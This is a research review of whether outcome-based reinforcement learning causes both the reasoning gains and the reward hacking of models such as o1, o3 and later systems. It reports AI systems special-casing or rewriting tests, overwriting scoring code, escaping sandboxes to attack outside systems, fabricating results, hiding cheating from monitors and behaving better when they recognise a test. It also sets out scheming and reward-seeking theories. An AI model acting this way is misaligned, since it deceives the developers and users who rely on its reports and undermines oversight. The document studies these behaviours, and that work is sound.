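# Outcome-based reinforcement learning as a joint cause of reasoning gains and reward hacking

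## Outcome rewards, reward hacking and what a joint cause would mean

Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains language models by scoring each attempt at a task only on its final result, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and making high-scoring attempts more likely. Since late 2024, AI developers have used it to build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These models are much better at mathematics, programming and long tasks than earlier models. Evaluators have also caught many of them exploiting weaknesses in tests to pass them, which is known as reward hacking. Researchers disagree about whether outcome-based training causes both the improvement and the hacking, and about whether the hacking reflects a learned drive for reward, a narrow habit, or only the ability to exploit a weak test.

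### How the training works

In each round of training, the model writes several attempts at a question, and a grader scores each one. The grader can be a suite of software tests, a program that compares the answer with a stored one, or another model. In the simplest version, the score is 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely and incorrect ones less likely (*ReSyn*, 2026). Over many thousands of questions, the model shifts toward whatever attempts the grader passes.

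Nothing in this loop checks how the model reached the result. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an almost minimal example. The model receives six digits and a table of rules that turns each digit into a pair of digits, so the correct answer is a string of twelve digits. The grader checks only the last pair, so a string with ten wrong digits and the right last pair earns the same reward as a correct answer.

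Developers still use two older methods. Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which response they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the score. *Tulu 3* (2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer, giving a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. It introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training on a score that an automatic check computes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the key advantage of RLVR as having no learned reward model, whose flaws could be hacked. There is a large exception, and it is the only failure the guide lists: a solution can pass the check without being correct.

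The method became prominent with OpenAI's o1 model, announced in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI put more computing power into reinforcement learning. The same announcement briefly mentions "interesting instances of reward hacking" during safety tests.

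OpenAI did not publish its training recipe, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that skipped the imitation stage, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. The model made 16 attempts at each question. It earned reward for a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning and answer between the required tags, but the reward did not constrain what the reasoning contained. For programming problems, the grader ran the code against a fixed set of test cases. During training, the model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check and reconsider its own work without being explicitly taught to.

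DeepSeek chose automatic checks partly to prevent reward hacking. The team had seen models exploit neural reward models in large-scale training, so it did not use reward models for reasoning tasks. It later used preference-based scores to make the final R1 more helpful, but only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to hacking. Automatic checks remove one weak grader, the neural reward model, but whether they prevent reward hacking depends on how good the checks are.

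### One task, three submissions

Suppose a developer asks a model to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and the model can read the four tests that will be used to grade it. The model might submit a general function that handles leap years correctly. It might instead submit a lookup table that returns the expected numbers for the four pairs of dates in the tests. This is test special-casing, which means writing code that returns the right output for the known tests without solving the general problem. Or the model might write a general function that ignores leap years, see one test fail, and report that it could not find the fault.

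The correct function and the lookup table earn the same reward, and the honest failure earns nothing. If whoever wrote the tests wrongly believed 1900 was a leap year, one test would expect two days between 28 February and 1 March 1900 instead of one. The correct function would then fail, and the lookup table would still pass.

| Submission | Four sound tests | Four tests, one of them wrong | New dates |
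|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general function | passes | fails | right |
| Lookup table | passes | passes | wrong |
| Faulty function, fault reported | fails | fails | right on some |

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built two of their eight experimental settings this way. They took programming problems, altered one test in each so that it expected a wrong output, and told the model it could stop without submitting code if it noticed a mistake. Any submission that passed every test, including the wrong one, counted as a hack.

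They define a hack as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that scores highly with the evaluation function. The lookup table meets both conditions. Some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training and call the rest "specification gaming", while others apply either name to both. The wider sense suits a question about what training does, because a model may learn an exploit in training and repeat it for a customer. It also covers the cases that evaluators have reported from finished models. For example, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that rewrote the tests or the scoring code.

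Reward hacking in this sense is older than reasoning models and does not require reinforcement learning. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces it to the use of proxies, such as passing unit tests for working code and user ratings for helpful conversation. One of his examples is an image classifier trained on labelled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, which partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture because some hospitals had more cases. So outcome-based training cannot cause all reward hacking. The dispute is about whether and how it explains reward hacking by recent models.

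A model's capabilities differ from its dispositions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A disposition is what the model tends to do when several actions are open to it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call this a propensity and illustrate it with a model that must choose the pot holding more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, however well the model can compare numbers. They predicted success on their tasks better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. A model that can write both the date function and the lookup table has two capabilities, and its disposition determines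 which one it submits.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree. A model seeks reward to the extent that it keeps track of its grader and adjusts its actions to fit what it thinks will score well. In their account, this can vary with the setting, so a model might reason about graders in programming tasks but hardly at all in ordinary conversation. Their definition leaves open why the model wants the grader's approval. It might value approval for its own sake, or want it in order to avoid modification and protect some other goal.

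A model can hack without seeking reward. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) recounts a well-known case in which a system learning to play a boat-racing game circled the checkpoints endlessly for points and never finished the course. Højmark and colleagues do not count such cases as reward-seeking, because the system had no awareness of its situation. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a programming case in which a model may have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about how its work is scored. A model can also seek reward without hacking. If it expects a careful reader to check the date function, it will write the general solution because it believes that solution will score.

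### Four ways skill and hacking could rise together

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and in every pair the later model hacked more. They could not determine how much of the increase came from exploits that the training had rewarded and how much came from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. A rise in both skill and hacking fits at least four causal patterns. These patterns imply different results if a developer repairs the training tasks by correcting the wrong tests and adding hidden ones until only genuine solutions score. Because no exploit can succeed on the repaired tasks, the developer would have to distinguish the patterns by observing how the trained model behaves on other tasks with weak tests.

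Training might raise skill and hacking separately. Rewarded solutions teach the model better methods, while the pressure to pass teaches it other habits. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* lists persistence, a search for creative solutions, a willingness to try long shots when there is no better option, and possibly attention to how the work is evaluated. Sound tests also encourage these habits, since a model that gives up on the date function scores zero however good the tests are. If this is right, repairing the tasks should preserve the gains in skill but only partly reduce hacking. Training would no longer reward exploits, but a model that had learned to keep trying until it passed could still use a lookup table when later tests allowed it.

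Perhaps the training increases hacking only by making models skilled enough to carry out exploits they were already willing to attempt. According to the same essay, many recent exploits would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to attempt them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when models from before the reasoning training sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings for a hack to be possible. If this explanation is right, repairing the tasks should make little difference to later hacking, provided the model ends up equally skilled. A model that reached the same skill level by imitation should also hack about as often.

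A stronger claim is that one acquired trait causes both results. If training instils a drive for reward, the model reasons about what the grader will reward and tries to produce it, which could help it learn. A comment on *Physics of RL*, an online essay with toy models of how reward-seeking might emerge, suggests that explicit reasoning about reward could lead a model to try effective strategies sooner and help it carry lessons from one training environment to another. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that a general motive can guide a model in an unfamiliar environment, where a collection of narrow habits does not help. The same drive would produce the general date function under strict tests and the lookup table under lax ones.

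The effect of repairing faulty tests is hardest to predict here. Faulty tests favour a drive for reward, because a model that tries to pass only the correct tests scores lower than one that tries to pass them all. Repairs remove that advantage, so a model trained from the start on sound tasks might be less likely to acquire the drive. But they create no pressure against it. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so training cannot penalise the first. A drive that was already present would survive the repairs and affect the model's behaviour under the next weak grader. Unlike the others, this pattern also predicts that preventing the drive would reduce the model's gains in skill.

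The remaining possibility is that a minority of flawed tasks causes the reward hacking and contributes little to the gains in skill. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* describes roughly this situation, in which developers intend reinforcement learning to teach useful skills, but the reward is sometimes misspecified and the pressure from the misspecified part generalises harmfully. Models would learn to hack on the faulty tasks and carry the behaviour to new ones. Repairing the faulty tasks should then return hacking to about its level before training while preserving the gains in skill, and removing them should work almost as well.

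These patterns can operate together, and a repair experiment alone will not always separate them. A partial fall in hacking would be consistent with either separately learned habits or a weakened drive for reward. Telling these apart requires other comparisons, such as matching models for skill or changing what a model believes about its grader. Outcome scoring is also more to blame under some patterns than others. If ability is the whole explanation, any method that produced equally able models would have the same effect. If flawed tasks are the whole explanation, the fault lies in the tests, but these may be hard to fix. *The behavioral selection model* argues that rewarding only the intended behaviour is already hard and will get harder as companies train on more difficult tasks.

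We therefore need evidence on two questions. The first is whether the models' reasoning gains and reward hacking have a joint cause or merely appear in the same training runs. The second is whether the training produces a motive. A model with a fixed habit of special-casing visible tests and a model that wants the grader's approval could submit the same lookup table for the same four dates. But if both were convinced that the grader now rewards an honest report of failure, only the model that wants approval would have a reason to change what it submits.

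## Reward hacking by reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's safety tests of o1 in 2024 produced an early case of reward hacking. In a hacking exercise, the model had to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a hidden string, but a fault in the test setup prevented the target from starting. The model found that it could reach the system running the exercise and got the string from there. OpenAI reported this as an anecdote and did not say how often such behavior occurred.

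Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, measured similar behaviour by telling models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from a later version of Palisade's paper. The early o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. OpenAI's later o3 model hacked in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board, and never won by ordinary play. The rates are this high partly because the models had no honest way to win.

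### Training runs and finished models in 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a system card, a document describing the model's testing and risks. Anthropic reported in the card that the model, when working as a coding agent, occasionally special-cased the tests or changed them to match its output, usually after several failed attempts at a general solution. Anthropic gave no rate but attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic could see the training, so its explanation is more credible than an outsider's guess.

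*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reports on the training of a model from the same family as o1. The model was trained on programming tasks in which it had to add a feature to existing code so that all the unit tests passed. It discovered two exploits that spread to nearly every training environment. One ended the run before all the tests had executed, and the other caused tests to be skipped. The rate of each exploit fell quickly once the team patched the bug behind it.

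Other exploits depended on a weakness in a particular problem. When the tests checked little of the code's behavior, the model wrote placeholder code. In other problems, it altered software that the tests relied on, recovered the reference solution from leftover files, or read the expected values from the test files. The team noticed, anecdotally, that the hacks became more complex and harder to detect as it scaled up reinforcement learning.

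To find the hacks, Baker and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, review the agent's work. It caught 95% of instances of the two widespread exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the actions and final output. Both figures may overstate how well the method works, because they cover exploits simple enough for a text search to find afterwards. But they suggest that outsiders, who often cannot read a model's full reasoning, will miss many hacks.

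Most outside evidence concerns finished models. A June 2025 report by METR, an independent evaluator, focused on reward hacking by o3 but also described similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one problem o3 eventually hacked in every run. Some hacks used an answer the scoring system had already computed. Others tampered with the timer, made every comparison with the correct answer return a match, or replaced the scoring code with a version that always gave full marks.

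One model's reward-hacking rate was below 1% or as high as 100%, depending on the task. One explanation METR suggests is that the model can see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, which makes it easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea. RE-Bench may also be harder, and METR ran it with different supporting software.

Misunderstanding does not explain all of these hacks. After o3 planned one of them, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently believed that it had done what the user wanted. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the one task where METR tried it. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research with real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts, although METR concedes that the scenario was recognisably contrived. METR also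 pays people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knows of only one comparable hack by them.

METR's test scores are not used as rewards in training the models. METR treats hacking on its tests as evidence that the models learned to cheat during training, on tasks that probably resembled its own. This inference is reasonable, but METR did not observe the training.

METR's counts of reward hacking are also uncertain. It looked for suspicious runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by asking a monitor model to look for cheating. On runs by an older Claude model, both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. Some cases are hard to classify. On one task, o3 often wrote code to read answers that did not exist, and METR decided to count this as hacking.

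ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini released in October 2025, avoids most of these judgements. They altered the tests in two sets of programming problems to contradict the written instructions. No program can satisfy both, so the share of tasks a model passes is its hacking rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. A drawback is that a programmer who notices the contradiction might sometimes conclude that the tests better reflect what the client wants.

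### Larger audits in 2026

By mid-2026, reward hacking was common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate for Sol depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

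| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as robust. The middle one has a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because discarding the runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen in any public model tested with the same agent software. In some runs, Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. In another task, it obtained hidden source code that set out the expected answer. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6, as quoted by R&D World.

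Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same tendency in cybersecurity tests. In the tasks in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model must find a hidden string by hacking within set limits. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model leaves the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models sometimes tried to cheat, GPT-5.4 at a rate of 14.1%. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target and probed the evaluation software for leaks.

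One of AISI's cases closely resembles the o1 incident. A configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

AISI also found that the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, so Baker and colleagues' 95% looks harder to repeat. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the cheating. When AISI asked the models about what they had done, they called it wrong less than half the time.

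Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to beat ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

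Estimates of how often models cheat on cybersecurity tasks vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites two earlier audits. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the Cybench benchmark, and a separate group found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, only one model never cheated. Models passed 41.5% of tasks on average under that prompt, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, and excluding them lowers the pass rate to 26.1%.

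Closer auditing may explain part of the gap, but so may differences in models, tasks and rules. The percentages also have different denominators, all logs for NIST's and only passes for Kouremetis's. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detected in data collected for other purposes, and are not absolute claims about any model.

Instructions had more effect here than on o3. The ordinary prompt did not forbid looking up solutions. A strict version, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the stricter wording increased cheating in four. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure.

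### Right answers without the intended reasoning

Models can also satisfy graders other than software tests in unintended ways. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined mathematics, physics and chemistry problems on which the grader checks only the final answer. It counts a solution as hacked if the answer is right but the model replaced the step the problem was meant to test with a shortcut, such as a numerical search, a formula guessed from memory, or a plausible answer checked against only some of the conditions.

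Such shortcuts were more frequent on harder problems, with a rate of 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on HLE, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. Depending on the model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers were hacked in this sense. Excluding these answers can change how models rank. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 48.1% against Kimi-K3's 46.9%, but 38.0% against 41.7% when only properly derived answers counted.

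How serious a hack is depends on what the problem was for. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves that the answer is right, which is enough for a user who only wanted the factors.

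The measurements also depend on an automatic judge. PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions, and the judge flagged only 61% of those they considered hacked. Ren and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds. But it follows from their figures that the experts considered about a third of the flagged solutions clean. For a model that seldom takes shortcuts, these false positives could push the measured rate above the true one.

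A further test gives firmer evidence that shortcuts raise scores. Ren and colleagues gave models a difficult set of mathematics problems, told them to avoid shortcuts, and allowed them to decline to answer. Accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%. A little over half of the lost correct answers had therefore come from shortcuts.

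### Ability and hacking rates across developers

The broadest comparison of current models dates from December 2026. It is a reward-hacking benchmark of 20 models in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results from an AI security company. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the rates on Gray Swan's page with others that Faisal reports.

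| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a scorer. In one of its examples, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is overreach but need not involve exploiting a grader.

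The large differences in how often models hack do not follow ability. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have the lowest rates here, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats nearly eight times as often as the newer Gemini 4 Neon. AISI also found no clear trend with capability, and concluded that the details of each model's training, including its alignment training, substantially shape the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol had a record cheating rate, but METR judged that it was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research.

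Ability could still matter. Developers differ in their training tasks, how carefully they check those tasks, and their safety training, and these differences could hide an effect of ability. Comparing one model before and after reinforcement learning removes some of this variation.

Low rates are difficult to interpret for the same reason. An OpenAI model had METR's highest detected rate in June 2026, and another had Gray Swan's lowest in November. The tests differ too much to measure the change between them. If the models did improve, OpenAI may have repaired faulty training tasks or trained more heavily against cheating. The newer models may also have become better at recognising a test. Outsiders can rarely check which explanation is right, because they do not see the training. Even METR, which could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, was testing a finished model.

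Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

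On a wider benchmark still in development, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two scored the same on Gray Swan's test. Some of Fable's cheating was easy to miss because the numbers in its descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first assumed that the automatic graders had flagged honest work.

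In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it was somewhat reassured that the model cheated so overtly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less overt cheating, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

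Evidence from everyday use is weaker still. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, 217 of which an automatic classifier labelled as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the reports can't show how often reward hacking occurs. They also favour failures that users notice, and a user may not notice that code which passes every test is only a lookup table.

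## The case that training instils a drive for reward

One explanation for the wide variety of recorded hacks is that outcome-based reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval by whatever means a task allows. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers train a model on thousands of different tasks, and the one thing they reward on all of them is the grader's approval.
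2. A model that works out what the grader will approve, and aims for that, scores well on nearly every task.
3. Training strengthens whatever produces high scores, so it favours such a model over one that loses points by sticking to what the developers intended.
4. One general aim is easier to learn than a separate rule for each kind of task.

If this is right, varied training should make reward-seeking more likely, and even a few faulty tests would give it an advantage over the intended behaviour.

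### How the argument developed

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra imagined a company training a model called Alex on many kinds of task, with scores from human raters and other measures of performance. Alex would learn a lot about its own training by reading about machine learning, doing machine-learning research for the company, and working out from its scores what the raters notice and miss. Cotra calls this knowledge situational awareness.

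When the raters hold a false belief, Alex would score higher by agreeing with them than by correcting them. Its best strategy across all tasks would be to work out how the raters will judge each answer and act accordingly, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Honesty could score as well only if Alex never found a task on which dishonesty scored higher. Hiring more careful raters would change which answers score well, but playing the training game would still be the best strategy.

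Unit tests don't share human raters' biases, but an incorrect test gives a model that plays the training game the same advantage that a biased rater does.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) proposed that, other things being equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Varied training breaks many accidental correlations. For example, a model trained only on small programming problems might learn to favour short code, and training on larger problems would correct that. But adding tasks cannot break the link between reward and the grader's approval in the same way, because the approval determines the reward. Ngo and colleagues add that a model could learn a goal tied to the scoring mechanism even if the rewards were well specified, since interfering with the mechanism can increase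 reward under any reward function.

Mallen and Shlegeris made this reasoning more explicit in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that lead to rewarded actions. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions the model believes will bring about a particular result. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the network contains anything resembling a desire.

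One way to predict which motivations will gain influence is to draw a diagram of causes and effects. For example, a coding agent's reward might be the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. One can then check whether pursuing a given motivation would raise that total. An agent motivated to pass only the correct tests would get less than the maximum reward.

Three kinds of motivation can lead an agent to earn the maximum reward in training. The agent might pursue reward itself. It might have some long-term goal and seek reward because doing well in training will give it influence later, which is called scheming. Or it might have several narrower motives, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing the reward model in another, that together produce the same behaviour.

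The diagram alone therefore gives no reason to expect a drive for reward. Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that training would produce a patchwork of habits, because a patchwork works badly on unfamiliar tasks. If the agent has no habit suited to a new task but knows what would score well, training will strengthen a general motive that uses this knowledge. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorising texts, because a general pattern helps to predict more texts.

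### What a reward-seeking model might want

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares a model's possible motives to those of an engineer. The engineer might simply want to make good widgets, or might want good performance reviews, either for their own sake or to get a raise. Similarly, a model that values reward for its own sake is a terminal reward-seeker, and one that seeks reward as a means to something else is an instrumental reward-seeker.

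The best-known reason for a model to seek reward instrumentally is to protect a goal. Training alters a model that scores badly, which might change its goals. Carlsmith recounts a hypothetical case in which developers are training a robot to go to place A, but its long-term goal is to go to place B. The robot goes to A until training ends, so that training doesn't change its goal, and then goes to B. In 2023 Carlsmith knew of no AI that had developed such a strategy naturally. Mallen and Shlegeris give Claude 3 Opus as a later, partial example, because it occasionally schemed to protect values such as animal welfare.

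These motives would lead to different behaviour in the date-function task and in what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful or unproductive act.

| What the model wants | Sound, hidden tests | Visible tests, one of them wrong | Honest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working date function | general function | general function, which fails | declines |
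| Reward for its own sake | general function | special-cases the wrong test | accepts |
| Reward as a means to later influence | general function | special-cases the wrong test | declines, to avoid modification |

No single column separates all three, and some of the results have other explanations. A model that wants later influence might suspect that the wrong test is a trap and submit the correct function. A model that wants the tests to pass would special-case the wrong test without caring about reward. Its behaviour would differ from a reward-seeker's only if the grader began to reward something other than passing.

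The motives can also be hard to separate. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that if a model only pursues reward during training, any further goal it had may fade. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds related motives, such as a model wanting its developers to deploy it regardless of the reward it receives.

Scheming is the most worrying form of instrumental reward-seeking. Even Carlsmith, who wrote a leading account of such reward-seeking, estimated the chance of scheming at only roughly 25% for a model with goals and situational awareness.

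### Why skill and reward-seeking might grow together

Højmark and colleagues hypothesise that outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, because tracking the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function. They think a model is more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it as it receives more of this training.

Working out what the grader checks also helps with honest work. A model writing the date function does better if it realises that the hidden tests probably include leap years and pairs of dates in reverse order, which a careful programmer would also consider. Ngo and colleagues give other examples of situational awareness helping with ordinary tasks. A model that knows what it knows can state its confidence accurately, and one that understands its own abilities can choose an approach that is likely to work. Training could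 therefore improve a model's understanding of its situation even if every test were sound, and that understanding would help it predict the grader.

Greater skill may encourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect more aware models to discover reward-seeking more readily, even without more reinforcement learning. Cotra points out that a model able to do machine-learning research must understand how developers score models, because that research includes writing automated rewards.

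There is some evidence that attention to the grader raises scores. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. But the reward could have fallen because the model hacked less, because it found fewer honest solutions, or because steering damaged its performance generally, so the result does not show that modelling the grader improves skill.

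Knowing what the grader checks is also different from being disposed to pursue its approval. Carlsmith assumes that any advanced model will need to understand the reward process, whatever its goals. Greater awareness of that process therefore makes reward-seeking possible, but training would still have to select for it.

### Objections to the premises

Mallen and Shlegeris concede that developers might use only a handful of reward functions across thousands of tasks, in which case one motive for each function could be enough. This is a serious problem for the argument when the rewards are verifiable, because "make the tests pass" and "match the stored answer" might cover most of a reasoning model's training. The argument therefore depends on how much the graders differ, which outsiders can rarely see.

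Like seeking approval, doing what the user asked earns reward on any task with a sound grader, so the case for reward-seeking depends heavily on tasks with faulty graders. Cotra suspects that a model would be more likely to play the training game than to be honest even if both earned the same reward, but does not argue for this. Developers can also give the intended aim a head start by describing it in training documents and demonstrating it in examples.

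Aiming for approval may take extra thought, particularly for an instrumental reward-seeker, which must first reason from its long-term goal to the need to score well. In Carlsmith's toy calculation, a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence, and this reasoning takes ten of them, or 0.1%. Carlsmith thinks this extra computation would outweigh any saving from having a simpler goal. It probably matters less for reasoning models, which can write thousands of words before they answer. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that speed might favour a collection of quick habits, although a reward-seeker could use the same habits most of the time.

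Training also cannot strengthen a strategy that the model never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without using hacks that would have earned reward, because the models never found them. Cotra warns against relying on this sort of limitation, arguing that a training method powerful enough to produce a transformative model is unlikely to keep favouring good behaviour when an obvious alternative consistently earns more reward. This reply becomes more persuasive as developers train harder, so it is weaker for o1 than for its successors.

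Even when a hack does earn reward, training might change the model's beliefs instead of its goals. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an aligned model that loses reward because it refuses to hard-code an answer to pass an incorrect test. It might come to believe that the developers want hard-coded answers, and still be trying to do what they want. Alex Turner objects more broadly that reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, which need not include any thought of reward.

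The claim that a general aim is easier to learn also needs qualifying. Carlsmith estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. A capable model needs such concepts anyway to understand its situation, so turning one into a goal may take almost no extra capacity. This weakens any claim that models will learn to want reward because it is a simpler goal than honesty. It matters less for the comparison between one aim and thousands of separate rules, which rests mainly on how each performs on new tasks.

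*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out the possibility that an AI might come to want different things by reflecting on its own aims. Others who take a drive for reward seriously treat it as one of several possibilities. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists it alongside goals that merely correlated with reward during training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to a drive to perform well in training and evaluations.

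### Observations that would count against the view

The hypothesis would lose support if researchers found any of the following:

- Models with extensive outcome-based training behave the same way whatever they believe the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues found a trend in the other direction during one training run of o3.
- Models that reach the same skill by imitation are just as sensitive to the grader's preferences.
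- Models repeat the kinds of exploit that training rewarded, but ignore an easy new one when they face an unfamiliar grader whose workings they understand.
- Models stop hard-coding outputs once developers convince them that this is unwanted, even though they know the tests still reward it.
- Models gain just as much skill when developers prevent them from attending to the grader during training. A drive for reward could still exist in that case, but it would not explain the gains.

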